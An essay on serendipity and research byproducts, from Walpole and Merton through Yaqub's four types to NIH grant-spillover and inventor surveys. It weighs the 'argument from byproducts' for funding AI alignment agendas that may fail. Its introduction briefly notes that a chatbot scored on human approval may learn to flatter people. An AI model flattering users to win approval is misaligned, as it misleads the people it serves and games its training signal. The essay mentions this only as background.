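# Spinoffs and serendipity in the history of science as precedents for byproducts of AI alignment research

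## What are byproducts, spinoffs and serendipitous discoveries?

A byproduct of research is a useful result that was not a stated goal of the programme that produced it. Work on poison gas during the Second World War led to a cancer treatment, and work on telephone noise helped start radio astronomy. Space agencies and armed forces cite such results when they defend their budgets, and historians and economists have long argued about how strongly these examples support that defence. The same question now comes up in AI safety, where defenders of uncertain or failed research sometimes cite its byproducts.

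The research they defend belongs to AI alignment, which tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters until it scores well on some measure, and the system can learn to score well in ways the developers did not want. For example, a chatbot scored on people's approval may learn to flatter them. An alignment agenda is a line of research with a stated plan for dealing with this problem. Some researchers try to decode a model's internal computations well enough to detect a harmful aim. Others try to use AI systems to help people check work that they could not check alone. No one has shown that any of these plans will work for systems far more capable than the people who oversee them, so every agenda has a real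 chance of failing.

### The argument from byproducts

According to the argument from byproducts, a research agenda that misses its goal may still deserve its funding because of what researchers find while pursuing it. An obvious candidate for such a byproduct is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. AI companies use it to build commercial chatbots.

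The argument has three premises. Goal-directed research often yields useful results that nobody planned. Without that research, the world would never have had those results or would have had them later. A funder can tell in advance that a given agenda is likely to yield some. The conclusion is that the agenda is worth funding even if it has little chance of reaching its own goal.

Each step depends on a question of fact: how often byproducts occur, how much of their value is due to the programme, and whether anyone can foresee them. If byproducts are rare, they add little to the expected value of any agenda. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery a year later, only one year of the benefits is due to the programme. And if nobody can tell which agendas will produce byproducts, a funder has to add the same expected amount to the value of each one. That might justify spending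 more on research as a whole, but it doesn't change how the agendas rank.

Writers use these terms loosely, and fixed definitions make the argument easier to test. Byproduct is the general term. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016), a science-policy paper from the University of Sussex, gives the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose efforts to remove static hiss from telephones helped to create radio astronomy. A spinoff is a byproduct that people outside the original programme, usually a space or military one, adopt as a product or technology. One example is nitrogen mustard, which passed from American chemical weapons research into cancer treatment.

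Spillover is a wider term for any effect of research outside the area the funders were paying for, good or bad, foreseen or not. The movement of lasers and MRI scanners from physics into medicine is a spillover, even though it no longer surprises anyone. Economists often use the word more narrowly, as Yaqub notes, for research by one organisation that another puts to use. Viagra would fall outside that narrower usage. Pfizer was developing the drug for angina when clinical trials revealed its effect on erectile dysfunction, and the company redirected the work largely in-house.

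The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, including whether others would have made the same discovery soon after. If a method is worth £10 million a year and a second laboratory would have found it two years later, the first laboratory has contributed about £20 million, however long the method stays in use. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money and people. A funder who puts five researchers on one agenda for a year gives up what they would have achieved on the best alternative, including its byproducts.

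### Serendipity from Walpole to Merton

Serendipity is an unexpected, beneficial discovery that depends on someone noticing something they came across by chance. The English antiquarian Horace Walpole coined the word in a letter of 28 January 1754 to the diplomat Horace Mann, after spotting what he took for a trace of a marriage between the Capello and Medici families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms. The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints the passage. Walpole took the word from a "silly fairy tale" about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had come down the road before him, because the grass had been eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. Walpole specified that "no discovery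 of a thing you are looking for comes under this description".

Later users dropped one part or another of this definition. Walpole's letters to Mann were published in 1833, and Campa (2008), in *Making Science by Serendipity*, records that no other writer used the word in print until Edward Solly did forty-two years later. Solly took it to mean "a particular kind of natural cleverness". A 1909 dictionary kept both the luck and the sagacity, while a 1952 one kept only "sheer luck". Campa blames such definitions for the mistaken belief that serendipity simply means accidental discovery. Walpole is also partly to blame, since his mule story is about detective reasoning and involves very little accident.

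Scientists who adopted the word in the twentieth century disagreed over the same ambiguity. A book review in American Scientist (2004) describes the two camps. The Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon liked to stress how many discoveries were unplanned. Other scientists found this dangerous, because if discoveries are accidents, it is hard to say what scientific expertise is for. They answered with Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind.

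The American sociologist Robert K. Merton brought serendipity into the social sciences and defined it more exactly. He wrote about the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action in 1936, first used the word serendipity in a 1945 footnote, and described what he called the serendipity pattern in 1948. *Serendipity and its study* (Foster and Ellis, 2014) sets out the pattern's parts. The observation is unanticipated, meaning that a test of one hypothesis yields a "fortuitous by product" that bears on another theory. It is anomalous because it clashes with prevailing theory or established facts. It is also strategic, meaning that it has implications for a general theory. In a passage that Campa quotes, Merton adds that this strategic quality depends more on what the observer brings to the observation than on the observation itself.

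Merton therefore also wrote of "serendipity lost". Several researchers had seen penicillin kill bacteria before anyone recognised the significance of this. A research programme can likewise produce everything needed for a byproduct without yielding one, because nobody on the project recognises what they have.

Merton also thought Walpole's exclusion of every discovery that someone was looking for was "too restrictive", since a researcher may reach the intended goal through an accident. Other scholars have kept such discoveries separate from unsought ones. Foster and Ellis report that Pek van Andel, who studied more than a thousand examples, used the term pseudoserendipity for cases in which people find, in a surprising way, what they were looking for. Much of this is a dispute about words, but it affects any count, because a tally that includes lucky arrivals at the intended goal will be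 larger than a tally of byproducts.

### Four types of serendipity

Yaqub turned the disagreement into a classification that sorts discoveries by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what kind of problem the discovery solved. Two of the types are named after Walpole and Merton. The Bushian type is named after Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who argued in 1945 against tying research to specific goals, and the Stephanian type after the economist Paula Stephan, who wrote of "finding answers to questions not yet posed".

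| | Solves the given problem, or one that already existed | Solves a different problem, or one that arises later |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted search | Mertonian: the intended goal by an unexpected route (vulcanised rubber) | Walpolian: a solution to a different problem (mustard gas and chemotherapy) |
| Untargeted search | Bushian: a solution to an existing problem that nobody on the project was trying to solve (saccharin) | Stephanian: a solution that waits for its problem (safety glass) |

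Yaqub's example of the Walpolian type is the birth of chemotherapy, but the version he gives is a legend. In that version, an explosion in 1943 exposed soldiers to mustard gas, investigators found that the men's white blood cell counts were falling, and someone saw a possible treatment for cancers in which those cells multiply. The explosion did happen, on 2 December 1943, when German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari and destroyed an American ship with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard gas bombs. But HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* shows that doctors at Yale had treated the first patient fifteen months earlier.

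The Yale work grew out of a government project to find an antidote to poison gas. Alfred Gilman and Louis Goodman, the pharmacologists who ran the experiments, found mustard gas too volatile to handle and switched to a more stable compound containing nitrogen. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pioneers in chemotherapy*, while looking for ways to counteract its toxicity they noticed that it killed lymph and white blood cells in rabbits, which suggested that it might also work on tumours. They tried it on a single mouse with an advanced tumour, and the tumour shrank after two doses. In August 1942 they moved on to a man with lymphoma, known in the medical literature as J.D., whose cancer had spread despite radiation and surgery. A month after the first injections, his doctors could find no sign of the cancer. The effect lasted only weeks, and he died 96 days after the treatment began.

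The corrected story is still Walpolian, since the team was looking for antidotes and found a cancer treatment. It is harder to tell whether chemotherapy would have been developed without the project. A physician had reported in 1919 that mustard gas depleted soldiers' white blood cells. In 1929 a pathologist in Leeds, who had hoped to make tumours in mice grow faster by irritating them, reported that the gas held them back. Doctors in New York had some success with a diluted solution on 13 skin cancer patients by 1931, and British researchers tried the gas against cancer in 1942, the same year as Yale. Since so many people were close to the discovery, the American antidote project probably brought chemotherapy forward rather than making it possible. But the New York work had gone no further, and it may have taken wartime money to revive the idea, so nobody can say how many years the project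 saved.

The Mertonian case is vulcanised rubber. In Yaqub's account, Charles Goodyear had searched for a decade for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, and got the material he wanted. The classification depends on the period a historian examines. Someone who looked only at the accident would see a chance discovery by a man with no particular aim, and would classify it as Bushian.

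Saccharin is the Bushian example. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed that his sandwich tasted unusually sweet. He went back to the laboratory, tasted the contents of every vessel on his bench, and traced the sweetness to a beaker that had boiled over. He had previously made the compound by another method but had no reason to taste it. People already wanted sweeteners, so the discovery had an immediate use. Even here the label is uncertain, because a sugar import company had set up and paid for the research programme, which makes the inquiry look more targeted.

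The discovery behind safety glass came before its use. In 1903 the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken pieces held together. A solution of cellulose nitrate had evaporated inside it and left a film that gripped the fragments. He saw a use for the film only later, when he learned that flying glass injured people in car accidents.

Some discoveries change type as people find more uses for them. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he found the polymer now called Teflon. It was at first too expensive to be useful, so Yaqub classes it as Stephanian. It became Walpolian when the developers of the atomic bomb used it to make gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas, which was a different problem from Plunkett's. Decades later it was used in cookware and pacemakers. Anyone who adds up the value of byproducts has to decide when to stop counting,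 and that choice can change the total enormously.

### How such discoveries happen

Yaqub also describes four mechanisms that make these episodes possible. He considers each necessary to some degree, but thinks none is likely to be enough alone.

Serendipity is theory-led when an expectation makes an odd result stand out. Judah Folkman had observed that tumours often stop growing while small, and reasoned that they must develop their own blood vessels to get bigger. His team was therefore already looking for substances that block vessel growth. When a fungus contaminated a dish of blood-vessel cells and stopped them growing, the team had a reason to keep the dish, which a laboratory without the theory might well have thrown away.

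In the observer-led mechanism, the discovery depends on who is looking and on their habits and instruments. About 500 people heard William Ramsay lecture in 1912 and saw the colours that an electric charge produced in his newly discovered gases, but only Georges Claude recognised that they could be used to make neon lights. Routine can also substitute for talent. A nurse noticed that jaundiced babies recovered faster when they lay near a sunny window, and because nurses report what they see, doctors followed it up. Light is now a standard treatment for jaundiced babies.

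Error-borne discoveries come from spills, contamination and broken procedures. Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from patients with stomach inflammation, but his laboratory discarded culture plates after 48 hours if nothing had appeared. Over an Easter weekend, someone left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness", which is enough disorder for unexpected results to appear but little enough that the experimenter can still trace their cause.

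Network-emergent serendipity depends on other people who supply information or skills that the discoverer lacks. Peter Agre was trying to isolate a blood-group protein when a second protein kept turning up in his tests. It looked like contamination until his haematology professor suggested that it might form a channel through the cell membrane, which Agre then proved. Close-knit groups can hinder serendipity if their members talk one another out of taking anomalies seriously.

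Research managers can act on these mechanisms. Yaqub warns that pressure for efficiency may suppress error-borne serendipity and narrow the range of methods that researchers try. He also found no sign that particular mechanisms go with particular types of serendipity, though he had not verified the examples he tested. A chi-squared test gave 10.82 with a p-value of 0.28, which means that if mechanism and type were unrelated, chance alone would produce a mismatch between observed and expected counts at least that large 28% of the time.

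### Where the examples come from

Most of the cases began as anecdotes. Merton collected material on serendipity for decades, and Yaqub spent six months in the archive of Merton's papers. He screened the titles of its 513 boxes, selected 38 to examine more closely and made detailed notes on 22. From these he compiled a database of 118 examples, each with the people involved, the discovery, a description of about 60 words and the sources. He later removed eight because they were simultaneous discoveries by independent researchers, remarkable only for the coincidence. He also drew examples from published books and articles.

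An example only had to be plausible to enter Merton's collection, so stories like the Bari legend could get in. Merton knew that many of the stories were exaggerated or apocryphal, and he wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but he never resolved most of them. Friends and colleagues sent him whatever they came across. One correspondent sent a cutting from an airline magazine and admitted that he could not see what was serendipitous about it.

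This does little harm to a typology, which needs varied cases more than verified ones. But the archive cannot be used to estimate how often serendipity occurs, because it contains discoveries that somebody had already called serendipitous and has no matching record of projects that produced nothing unexpected. The share of the 118 examples in each type reflects only which stories people like to tell.

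Reporting habits can also make serendipity look rarer or more common than it was. Scientific papers leave out dead ends and accidents, and researchers may not mention a lucky break for fear of looking less competent, so some serendipity goes unrecorded. Funding documents can make a planned result look like a byproduct, because applicants propose what they think will win the money, which may differ from what they expect to find, and funders may privately hope for benefits outside the official target.

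### Which type fits an alignment agenda

The argument from byproducts concerns an agenda that has a goal, may miss it, and yields something else. Only Walpolian discoveries fit this description. In a Mertonian case the programme reached its goal, so nobody needs byproducts to defend it. Bushian and Stephanian discoveries come from people without a defined target, and they are relevant to how much freedom scientists should have. X-rays are therefore the wrong precedent for defending a failed agenda, since Wilhelm Röntgen found them while repeating another physicist's experiments with no particular problem to solve.

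Even Walpolian cases vary in how well they fit. The closest fit is a drug such as imipramine, which failed as a treatment for schizophrenia before doctors found that it relieved depression. Eduard Buchner's 1897 discovery fits less well. He wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation and found that yeast extract without living cells could still ferment sugar, which opened the field of enzymology. The value of that finding did not depend on whether his original project succeeded.

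Walpolian discoveries also strengthen one argument for public funding of research. Economists have long held that private firms spend too little on research because rivals can copy the results. Yaqub adds that a firm may be unable to make sense of an unexpected result that someone else could exploit, which widens the gap between the research's value to the firm and its value to society. A government or charity that cares about the value to society has reason to count byproducts that a company would ignore. This reasoning applies to any research with surprising results, so it doesn't favor alignment research in particular.

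Defenders of basic research have often cited serendipity in its favour, assuming that chance discoveries come mainly to scientists who follow their curiosity. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for untargeted research or weaken the case for targeted research. Two of his four types of serendipity arise in targeted work, and if serendipity is as common there as elsewhere, a standard argument for basic research is weaker. Thompson and Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity in research and development*, reach a similar view from studying pharmaceutical and other life-science organisations. They argue that ordinary research regularly produces "excess value" that nobody collects, and they see little reason to expect fewer chance discoveries from directed research than from curiosity-led research. Neither work measures how often chance discoveries occur in each kind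 of research, so this remains a plausible presumption. Thompson and Copeland think any difference depends on whether researchers have the time and freedom to follow an unexpected result away from the original project, which a team under pressure to deliver quickly may lack.

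## How often does research funded for one purpose produce results for another?

Measuring how often research funded for one purpose produces results for another requires records of both what researchers set out to do and what they produced, including the unremarkable cases. The largest such records come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest single funder of biomedical research, with a budget of about $45 billion in 2023. NIH leaders have a stake in the answer. When critics complained in 1997 that the agency's spending did not match the burden of disease, its director, Harold Varmus, replied that research aimed in one direction often brings benefits in another. Patients' groups that lobby for funding for their own disease assume that much of the benefit will go to that disease.

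### NIH grants and the papers that came from them

In 2008, at the request of Congress, NIH began to tag its grants with standard categories, including diseases such as malaria and research areas such as genetics. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) used these tags to compare what NIH funded with what researchers published. They call a paper's category unexpected if the grant behind the paper was not tagged with it. For example, if a grant is tagged "cancer" and "breast cancer", and a resulting paper belongs to "cancer", "breast cancer" and "genetics", then "genetics" is unexpected, as are a third of the paper's categories overall.

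The study started from 742,339 NIH records for 2008 to 2016. It merged renewals of the same grant and removed records that had no tags, lacked a usable abstract or belonged to grants from before 2008. It also excluded grants that had produced no paper that could be categorised. This left 90,962 grants worth $94.1 billion, which formed 1,251,826 pairs, each linking a grant to a paper it supported. The pairs contain only 715,961 different papers because many papers had support from several grants.

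NIH tags grants by category but does not tag papers. Aslan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels, on the tagged grant abstracts and ran it on the papers' abstracts. They tried 11 algorithms and chose a linear support vector classifier, which turns each abstract into a list of word frequencies, with less weight on words that appear in most abstracts. For each category, it learns a boundary between the abstracts that belong and those that do not.

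To test the classifier, the researchers held back a tenth of the grant abstracts and compared its tags for them with NIH's. Each grant's score was the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If NIH had chosen "cancer" and "breast cancer", and the classifier chose both plus "clinical research", the score would be two out of three. The median score was 80%, or 91% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, such as "cancer" in place of "breast cancer".

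That test covered only grants, and scientists may describe their work differently in a paper. The team therefore drew 40 disease-focused grants at random, with one paper from each. They shuffled the abstracts and had two expert reviewers independently assign each one to the International Classification of Diseases, a different scheme from NIH's. Two pairs dropped out because one of their abstracts fitted no disease code. Of the remaining 38, the classifier had found an unexpected disease category in 19, and the reviewers agreed on 18 of those. In the other 19, the reviewers found a new disease in 4. The two methods agreed on 33 of the 38 pairs, and the reviewers found new diseases in slightly more pairs than the classifier did (22 against 19). The sample was small and the check covered only diseases, but the result makes it unlikely that most of the classifier's unexpected categories were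 errors.

Across all the pairs, 70% of papers had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. Part of this comes from near-duplicate categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". When Aslan and colleagues merged categories that often occur together into 32 clusters, the figures fell to 58% and 33%. The 33% is an average share of a paper's categories, so it does not mean that a third of grants produced unexpected results. Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11% after merging.

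Classifier errors explain only a little of this. The team used the held-back grants to measure how often the classifier wrongly assigned each category. They then deleted unexpected categories at random at those rates, and repeated this 100 times. The share of papers with any unexpected category fell from 70% to 66%, or from 58% to 55% with merged categories. They consider this a cautious estimate because they corrected for false alarms but not for categories the classifier had missed.

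### What an unexpected category means

Aslan and colleagues count a category as unexpected if it was missing from the grant's tags, even if the investigator foresaw it. An investigator may have planned from the start to test a cancer technique on another disease, and they suggest interviews and surveys to find out how often this happens. They therefore measured both foreseen and unforeseen spillover, and we don't know what part of it consists of byproducts.

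Some categories also describe a way of working, such as "clinical research" or "biotechnology". If a laboratory grant on diabetes leads to a paper about diabetic patients, the paper may be assigned "clinical research" as an unexpected category, even though this was the hoped-for result. Merging categories can cause the opposite error. One cluster contains HIV/AIDS, malaria, influenza and Lyme disease, so a discovery about influenza from a malaria grant would count as on target.

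Joint funding may also inflate the rates. Suppose a diabetes grant and a cancer grant both support a paper about the link between the two diseases. The paper belongs to both categories, so each grant appears to have produced something unexpected, even though both paid for work on their own subject. The average paper appears in about 1.75 pairs, so this could be common. Large grants also produce many papers, so they count more in the results. The average grant in the sample was worth $1.03 million, but the average across pairs was $3.86 million.

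A result that falls in a new category isn't necessarily valuable, either. Citations are a rough test of value, since scientists tend to cite work they find useful. Highly cited papers crossed categories about as often as the rest. When the team looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, their results changed by at most 1.4%.

These figures partly support both sides of the old argument at NIH. Most papers touched a subject that the grant had not named, as Varmus would expect. But 87% also stayed in at least one of the grant's categories, so someone who pays for work on a disease will usually get some work on that disease. The same project often produces both expected and unexpected work. An agenda that fails and leaves only byproducts would look more like the 13% of papers that fell outside all the grant's categories, although even for those papers, nobody checked whether the project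 had met its goal.

### Which grants had more spillover

If some kinds of grant reliably produced more spillover, a funder seeking spillover could choose them. Aslan and colleagues looked for such patterns with regressions, which estimate how the outcome changes with one feature while the others stay the same. They also allowed for differences between NIH's institutes and between starting years. The table gives their main estimates in percentage points, with similar categories merged.

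| Feature | Chance that a paper has any unexpected category | Share of a paper's categories that are unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Grant came from a targeted call | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| Grant was disease-oriented | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| Grant was for clinical research | +2.1 | −1.8 |
| Grant was larger by $10 million | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Paper appeared one year later | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Grant carried one more category | −2.7 | −2.9 |
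| Grant was an R01 or equivalent, NIH's main type for investigators' own ideas | −6.6 | −4.8 |

In a targeted call, an NIH institute sets money aside for a narrow area and invites applications. The researchers were surprised to find that grants from these calls produced slightly more spillover than other grants. They should have produced less if directing scientists towards a problem kept them from straying beyond it. The difference shrank to 3.1 and 1.9 points when the team compared only R01 and equivalent grants. The varied origins of targeted calls may explain part of the pattern. Some come from Congress or from campaigners for a disease, while NIH managers use others to support unusual science that ordinary peer review tends to reject. The data do not separate these two kinds of call.

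Disease-oriented grants mostly had slightly less spillover, as people who favour basic research would predict. But with the original, unmerged categories, they were as likely as other grants to produce a paper with an unexpected category. Among R01 and equivalent grants, they were 1.8 points more likely to do so. Clinical grants more often led to a paper with at least one new category, but new categories made up a smaller share of the total.

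Later papers showed more spillover, which fits the idea that researchers drift from their original plan. Larger grants showed only slightly more spillover. An extra $10 million, nearly ten times the average grant, was associated with an increase of about one point. The effect of extra categories is partly arithmetic, because a grant that already has more categories leaves fewer for a paper to add.

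Together, these features are weak predictors of which papers crossed categories. Measured by adjusted R-squared, the regressions explained about 6% of the variation in whether a paper had any unexpected category, or 9% after merging. Among R01 and equivalent grants alone, they explained less than 3%. They explained 24% of the variation in the share of unexpected categories, but the number of tags on the grant would account for about 15 percentage points of that by itself.

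These are also correlations. Large grants may have more spillover because NIH gives them to centres that already work on several diseases, so doubling the size of a small grant would not necessarily increase its spillover.

### From grants to company patents

Aslan and colleagues counted only papers, and only those by the grant holders, but much of the value of research appears when someone else uses it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced NIH money to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. They linked each grant to the papers it supported, and those papers to the patents that cited them, regardless of which disease the patent concerned or how long the company had taken. Earlier researchers had usually compared spending on a disease with later progress against the same disease, which misses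 any benefit for other diseases.

Citations alone cannot show that NIH funding made a difference, because NIH may spend most in areas that are already promising, where companies would have filed patents anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by using a quirk in how NIH chooses what to fund.

NIH separates the scientific review of applications from their funding. About 180 committees judge scientific quality, each ranking all the applications in one field, such as cell signalling, whether they concern cancer or heart disease. The applications are funded by 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. Each institute funds the applications assigned to it in order of the ranks they received from the different committees, until its budget runs out.

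An application's chances therefore depend on the other applications assigned to the same institute that year. A cell-signalling project on cancer might rank well in its committee but go unfunded because the cancer institute received unusually many highly ranked projects from other fields, while an equally good project on heart disease might be funded. As a result, two research areas with equally good applications can receive different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Azoulay and colleagues compared later patenting in areas that received these funding windfalls with patenting in similar areas that did not. They report that the windfalls look random and that applicants could not have predicted them.

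They also had to consider crowding out, in which companies cut their own research because the government is already doing it. So they counted company patents on related subjects, including those that cited no NIH-funded paper. If public money had only replaced private money, the total number of patents would not have risen.

In the 2017 revision of the paper, an extra $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to 2.3 additional company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the funding institute covered. Aslan and colleagues put this share at over half, citing the version published in 2019.

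This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a count of paper categories, because a company had to think the idea worth the cost of a patent. It is also better evidence on the counterfactual, because it estimates what the extra money added. But patents differ greatly in value, and many never lead to a product. Much of the crossing from one purpose to another was also probably foreseeable. Most NIH money goes to basic research, and a committee that funds work on cell signalling knows that cells in every organ send signals. When Novartis developed Gleevec, a treatment for a form of leukaemia, it drew on decades of publicly funded research into gene mutation and cell signalling. Funders pay for such knowledge partly because they expect it to have many uses. The share of one half therefore reflects how general NIH research is at least as much as how often its uses are unexpected.

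### What inventors say about their patents

Only the people who did the work can say whether they planned a result, and researchers have asked them in two pairs of surveys. In *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, Nagaoka and Walsh (2009) surveyed inventors about one patent each held. They chose inventions whose owners had applied for patents in Japan and Europe and obtained one in the United States, which screens out many trivial inventions. Inventors responded about 3,658 patents in Japan and 1,919 in the United States, response rates of 21% and 24%, respectively.

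A survey of inventors in the United States and Japan asked how each patented invention came about, using a question based on PatVal, an earlier survey of European inventors. The invention could have been the goal of a research project, an expected by-product of one, or an unexpected by-product. It could also have started as an idea from outside research and development, or have involved no research at all. About half the patents in each country were the intended result of a project. Unexpected by-products made up 11% of patents in the United States and 3.4% in Japan.

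The gap narrows when expected by-products are included. These made up 12% of the American patents and 23% of the Japanese ones, bringing by-products of both kinds to roughly a quarter of the total in each country. Japanese inventors were far more likely to say that they had expected their by-products. Nagaoka and Walsh suggest that companies in the two countries may define the scope of their projects differently. If a company plans a project broadly, fewer results fall outside the plan.

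In Japan, unexpected by-products made up 4% of the patents from projects to improve an existing business and 9% of those from exploratory projects to build up a company's technology. In the United States, the rate was nearly the same for both kinds of project.

The inventors also compared the economic value of their patent with that of others in the same field. In the United States, they put 15% of the intended inventions in the top tenth, against 5.5% of the unexpected by-products. In Japan the figure was 13% for both. Roughly, then, out of every 100 American patents, about 50 were intended inventions, of which 7 or 8 were in the top tenth, and 11 were unexpected by-products, of which fewer than one was. Out of every 100 Japanese patents, about 6 or 7 were intended inventions in the top tenth, and less than half of one was an unexpected by-product in the top tenth. In both countries, intended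 inventions supplied over ten times as many top-rated patents as unexpected by-products did. However, inventors may misjudge their own work, and a few exceptional by-products could be worth more than all the rest.

### What scientists say about their papers

Scientists report surprises far more often than inventors do. For *Knowledge Creation Process in Science* (2011), Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues surveyed about 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States who had published papers, across all fields. About a third of the sampled papers were among the 1% most cited in their field, and the rest were chosen at random. Roughly a quarter of the scientists contacted replied.

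The survey asked researchers whether their work had answered questions that the team had not originally posed. This is Paula Stephan's definition of serendipity, and it does not require an accident. Researchers in the United States said yes for 42% of ordinary papers and 49% of highly cited ones. In Japan the figures were 65% and 75%.

Most of that gap comes from a difference between the questionnaires. American scientists answered yes only if the main result of the paper was serendipitous, while Japanese scientists could also count secondary results. A follow-up survey in Japan asked about main results alone, and the rate fell to 40%, close to the American rate.

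Other answers show that research seldom goes entirely as expected. Among ordinary papers in both countries, only 17% had both a main result that matched the team's expectations and a project that went as planned. For highly cited papers, the figure was 14% in the United States and 11% in Japan. Authors said the main result was more significant than they had expected in over half of the ordinary papers and about 70% of the highly cited ones. But teams often don't publish disappointing results, so published papers would show this pattern even if most surprises were disappointing.

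Projects that changed course were also more likely to yield serendipitous results. Projects changed course most often when they sought both basic understanding and the solution to a practical problem, a combination that the political scientist Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research.

Differences between fields were less consistent. In the United States, computer science and mathematics had the highest rates, at 58% for ordinary papers and 67% for highly cited ones, but in Japan they were below the average for the natural sciences.

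In *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance*, Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015) used the same survey to study whether serendipity leads to better science. In an earlier working-paper version, Murayama and colleagues report that about 55% of all respondents made their main finding through serendipity. That figure is close to the rate from pooling both countries' original answers, so it probably includes Japanese scientists who were thinking of a secondary result. The rate for main findings is more likely between 40% and 50%.

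A simple comparison in the working paper found no significant link between serendipity and the number of citations. The economists argue that this comparison is misleading because teams publish unexpected results only if they judge them worthwhile, so the data leave out the surprises they dismissed. After a statistical correction for this selection, they found that serendipity raised citations. That conclusion depends on whether the correction removes the bias without adding another. Nagaoka and colleagues' figures are consistent with it, since highly cited papers were more often serendipitous in both countries, but the difference was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

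Murayama and colleagues also found that serendipity was more common when the leading scientist also managed the project. Such a scientist can pursue an odd result without persuading a separate manager. The advantage was smaller in larger projects. Teams that separated the two roles published more papers, so a funder who wants more byproducts may have to accept less planned output.

### Why the rates differ so much

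The rates run from about 3% to 75%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| Source | What counts | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aslan and colleagues | The paper has at least one category absent from the grant | Grant-paper pairs | 70% (58% after merging) |
| Aslan and colleagues | The category is absent from the grant | Categories on an average paper | 40% (33% after merging) |
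| Aslan and colleagues | The paper has no category in common with the grant | Grant-paper pairs | 13% (11% after merging) |
| Azoulay and colleagues | The patent is for a disease outside the funding institute's area | Company patents resulting from NIH funding | About half |
| Nagaoka and Walsh | The inventor calls the invention an unexpected by-product | Patents | 11% in the US, 3.4% in Japan |
| Nagaoka and colleagues | The scientist says the work answered a question not originally posed | Papers | 42–49% in the US, 65–75% in Japan (40% for main results only) |
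| Murayama and colleagues | The same question, with both countries pooled | Papers | About 55% |

In the NIH data, 70% of papers had at least one category that was absent from the grant, but only 13% had no category in common with it, so the rate depends heavily on the threshold. A paper with several categories has several chances to include a new one. If every paper had five categories, and each category had an independent 20% chance of being absent from the grant, 67% of papers would have at least one new category. Research that mostly stays on its subject can therefore still produce a high rate when one new category is enough.

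The form of the question has a similar effect in the surveys. Inventors had to choose one description of how their patent came about, so an invention that met its goal and also solved another problem would normally count as intended. A scientist with a similar result could answer yes when asked about serendipity. This difference alone would push the scientists' rate above the inventors'. Companies also have less reason to patent discoveries outside their business, so some of their by-products never enter the sample. Japanese respondents reported fewer surprises than Americans in the survey of inventors but more in the survey of scientists, a reversal that is easier to explain by wording than by national habits of research.

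Azoulay and colleagues' share is high for a different reason. They followed the research beyond the laboratory that produced it, and other people had years to find new uses for it. A count limited to the grant holder's own papers leaves those uses out. Their share is high even though they drew the boundaries around whole disease areas, which should make crossings rarer than NIH's finer tags do.

None of these rates measures the chance that a programme that misses its goal will still produce something valuable. The surveys started from existing papers and patents, and Aslan and colleagues left out grants without papers, so the denominators omit projects that produced nothing. Azoulay and colleagues' figure of 2.3 patents per $10 million includes money spent on failures, but it combines planned and unplanned results. To estimate this chance, researchers would have to start with a list of projects,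 find those that missed their goals, and trace what came of each one.

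## Did useful technologies come from free inquiry or from research with a goal?

Most studies of where useful technologies come from start with a technology that works and trace it back to the discoveries behind it. US government agencies paid for two large studies of this kind in the 1960s. The results bore on an argument about research funding that had begun during the Second World War.

### The dispute between Bush and Kilgore

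Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted the government to plan research around the country's needs. From 1942 he introduced a series of bills for a federal science agency. The agency would answer to the president, spread research money across the states and keep the resulting patents in public hands. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime office that organised American military research, wanted scientists to run the agency and choose their own topics.

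In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to President Truman, Bush defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends". He argued that it produces general knowledge, which engineers and doctors later use to solve practical problems. Because nobody can say in advance which discoveries will be needed, he thought the government should support able scientists and let them choose what to study. He also feared that, under pressure for quick results, applied research would crowd out basic research.

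The war seemed to support Kilgore, since microwave radar and the atomic bomb both came from large projects with definite goals. Bush replied that wartime researchers had mostly applied existing knowledge. Both points can be true, because a project may need a plan and also depend on older, unplanned discoveries.

Congress compromised in 1950 when it created the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president appoints its director, as Kilgore wanted, but scientists propose most of the topics, as Bush wanted. NIH has faced a similar tension between improving health and advancing science. Sampat (2012), in *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH*, considers how the agency has nevertheless kept the support of both parties. He attributes this partly to the "serendipity hypothesis", the belief that progress against a disease often comes from research on something else, and partly to "safety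 valves" that let NIH occasionally target particular diseases.

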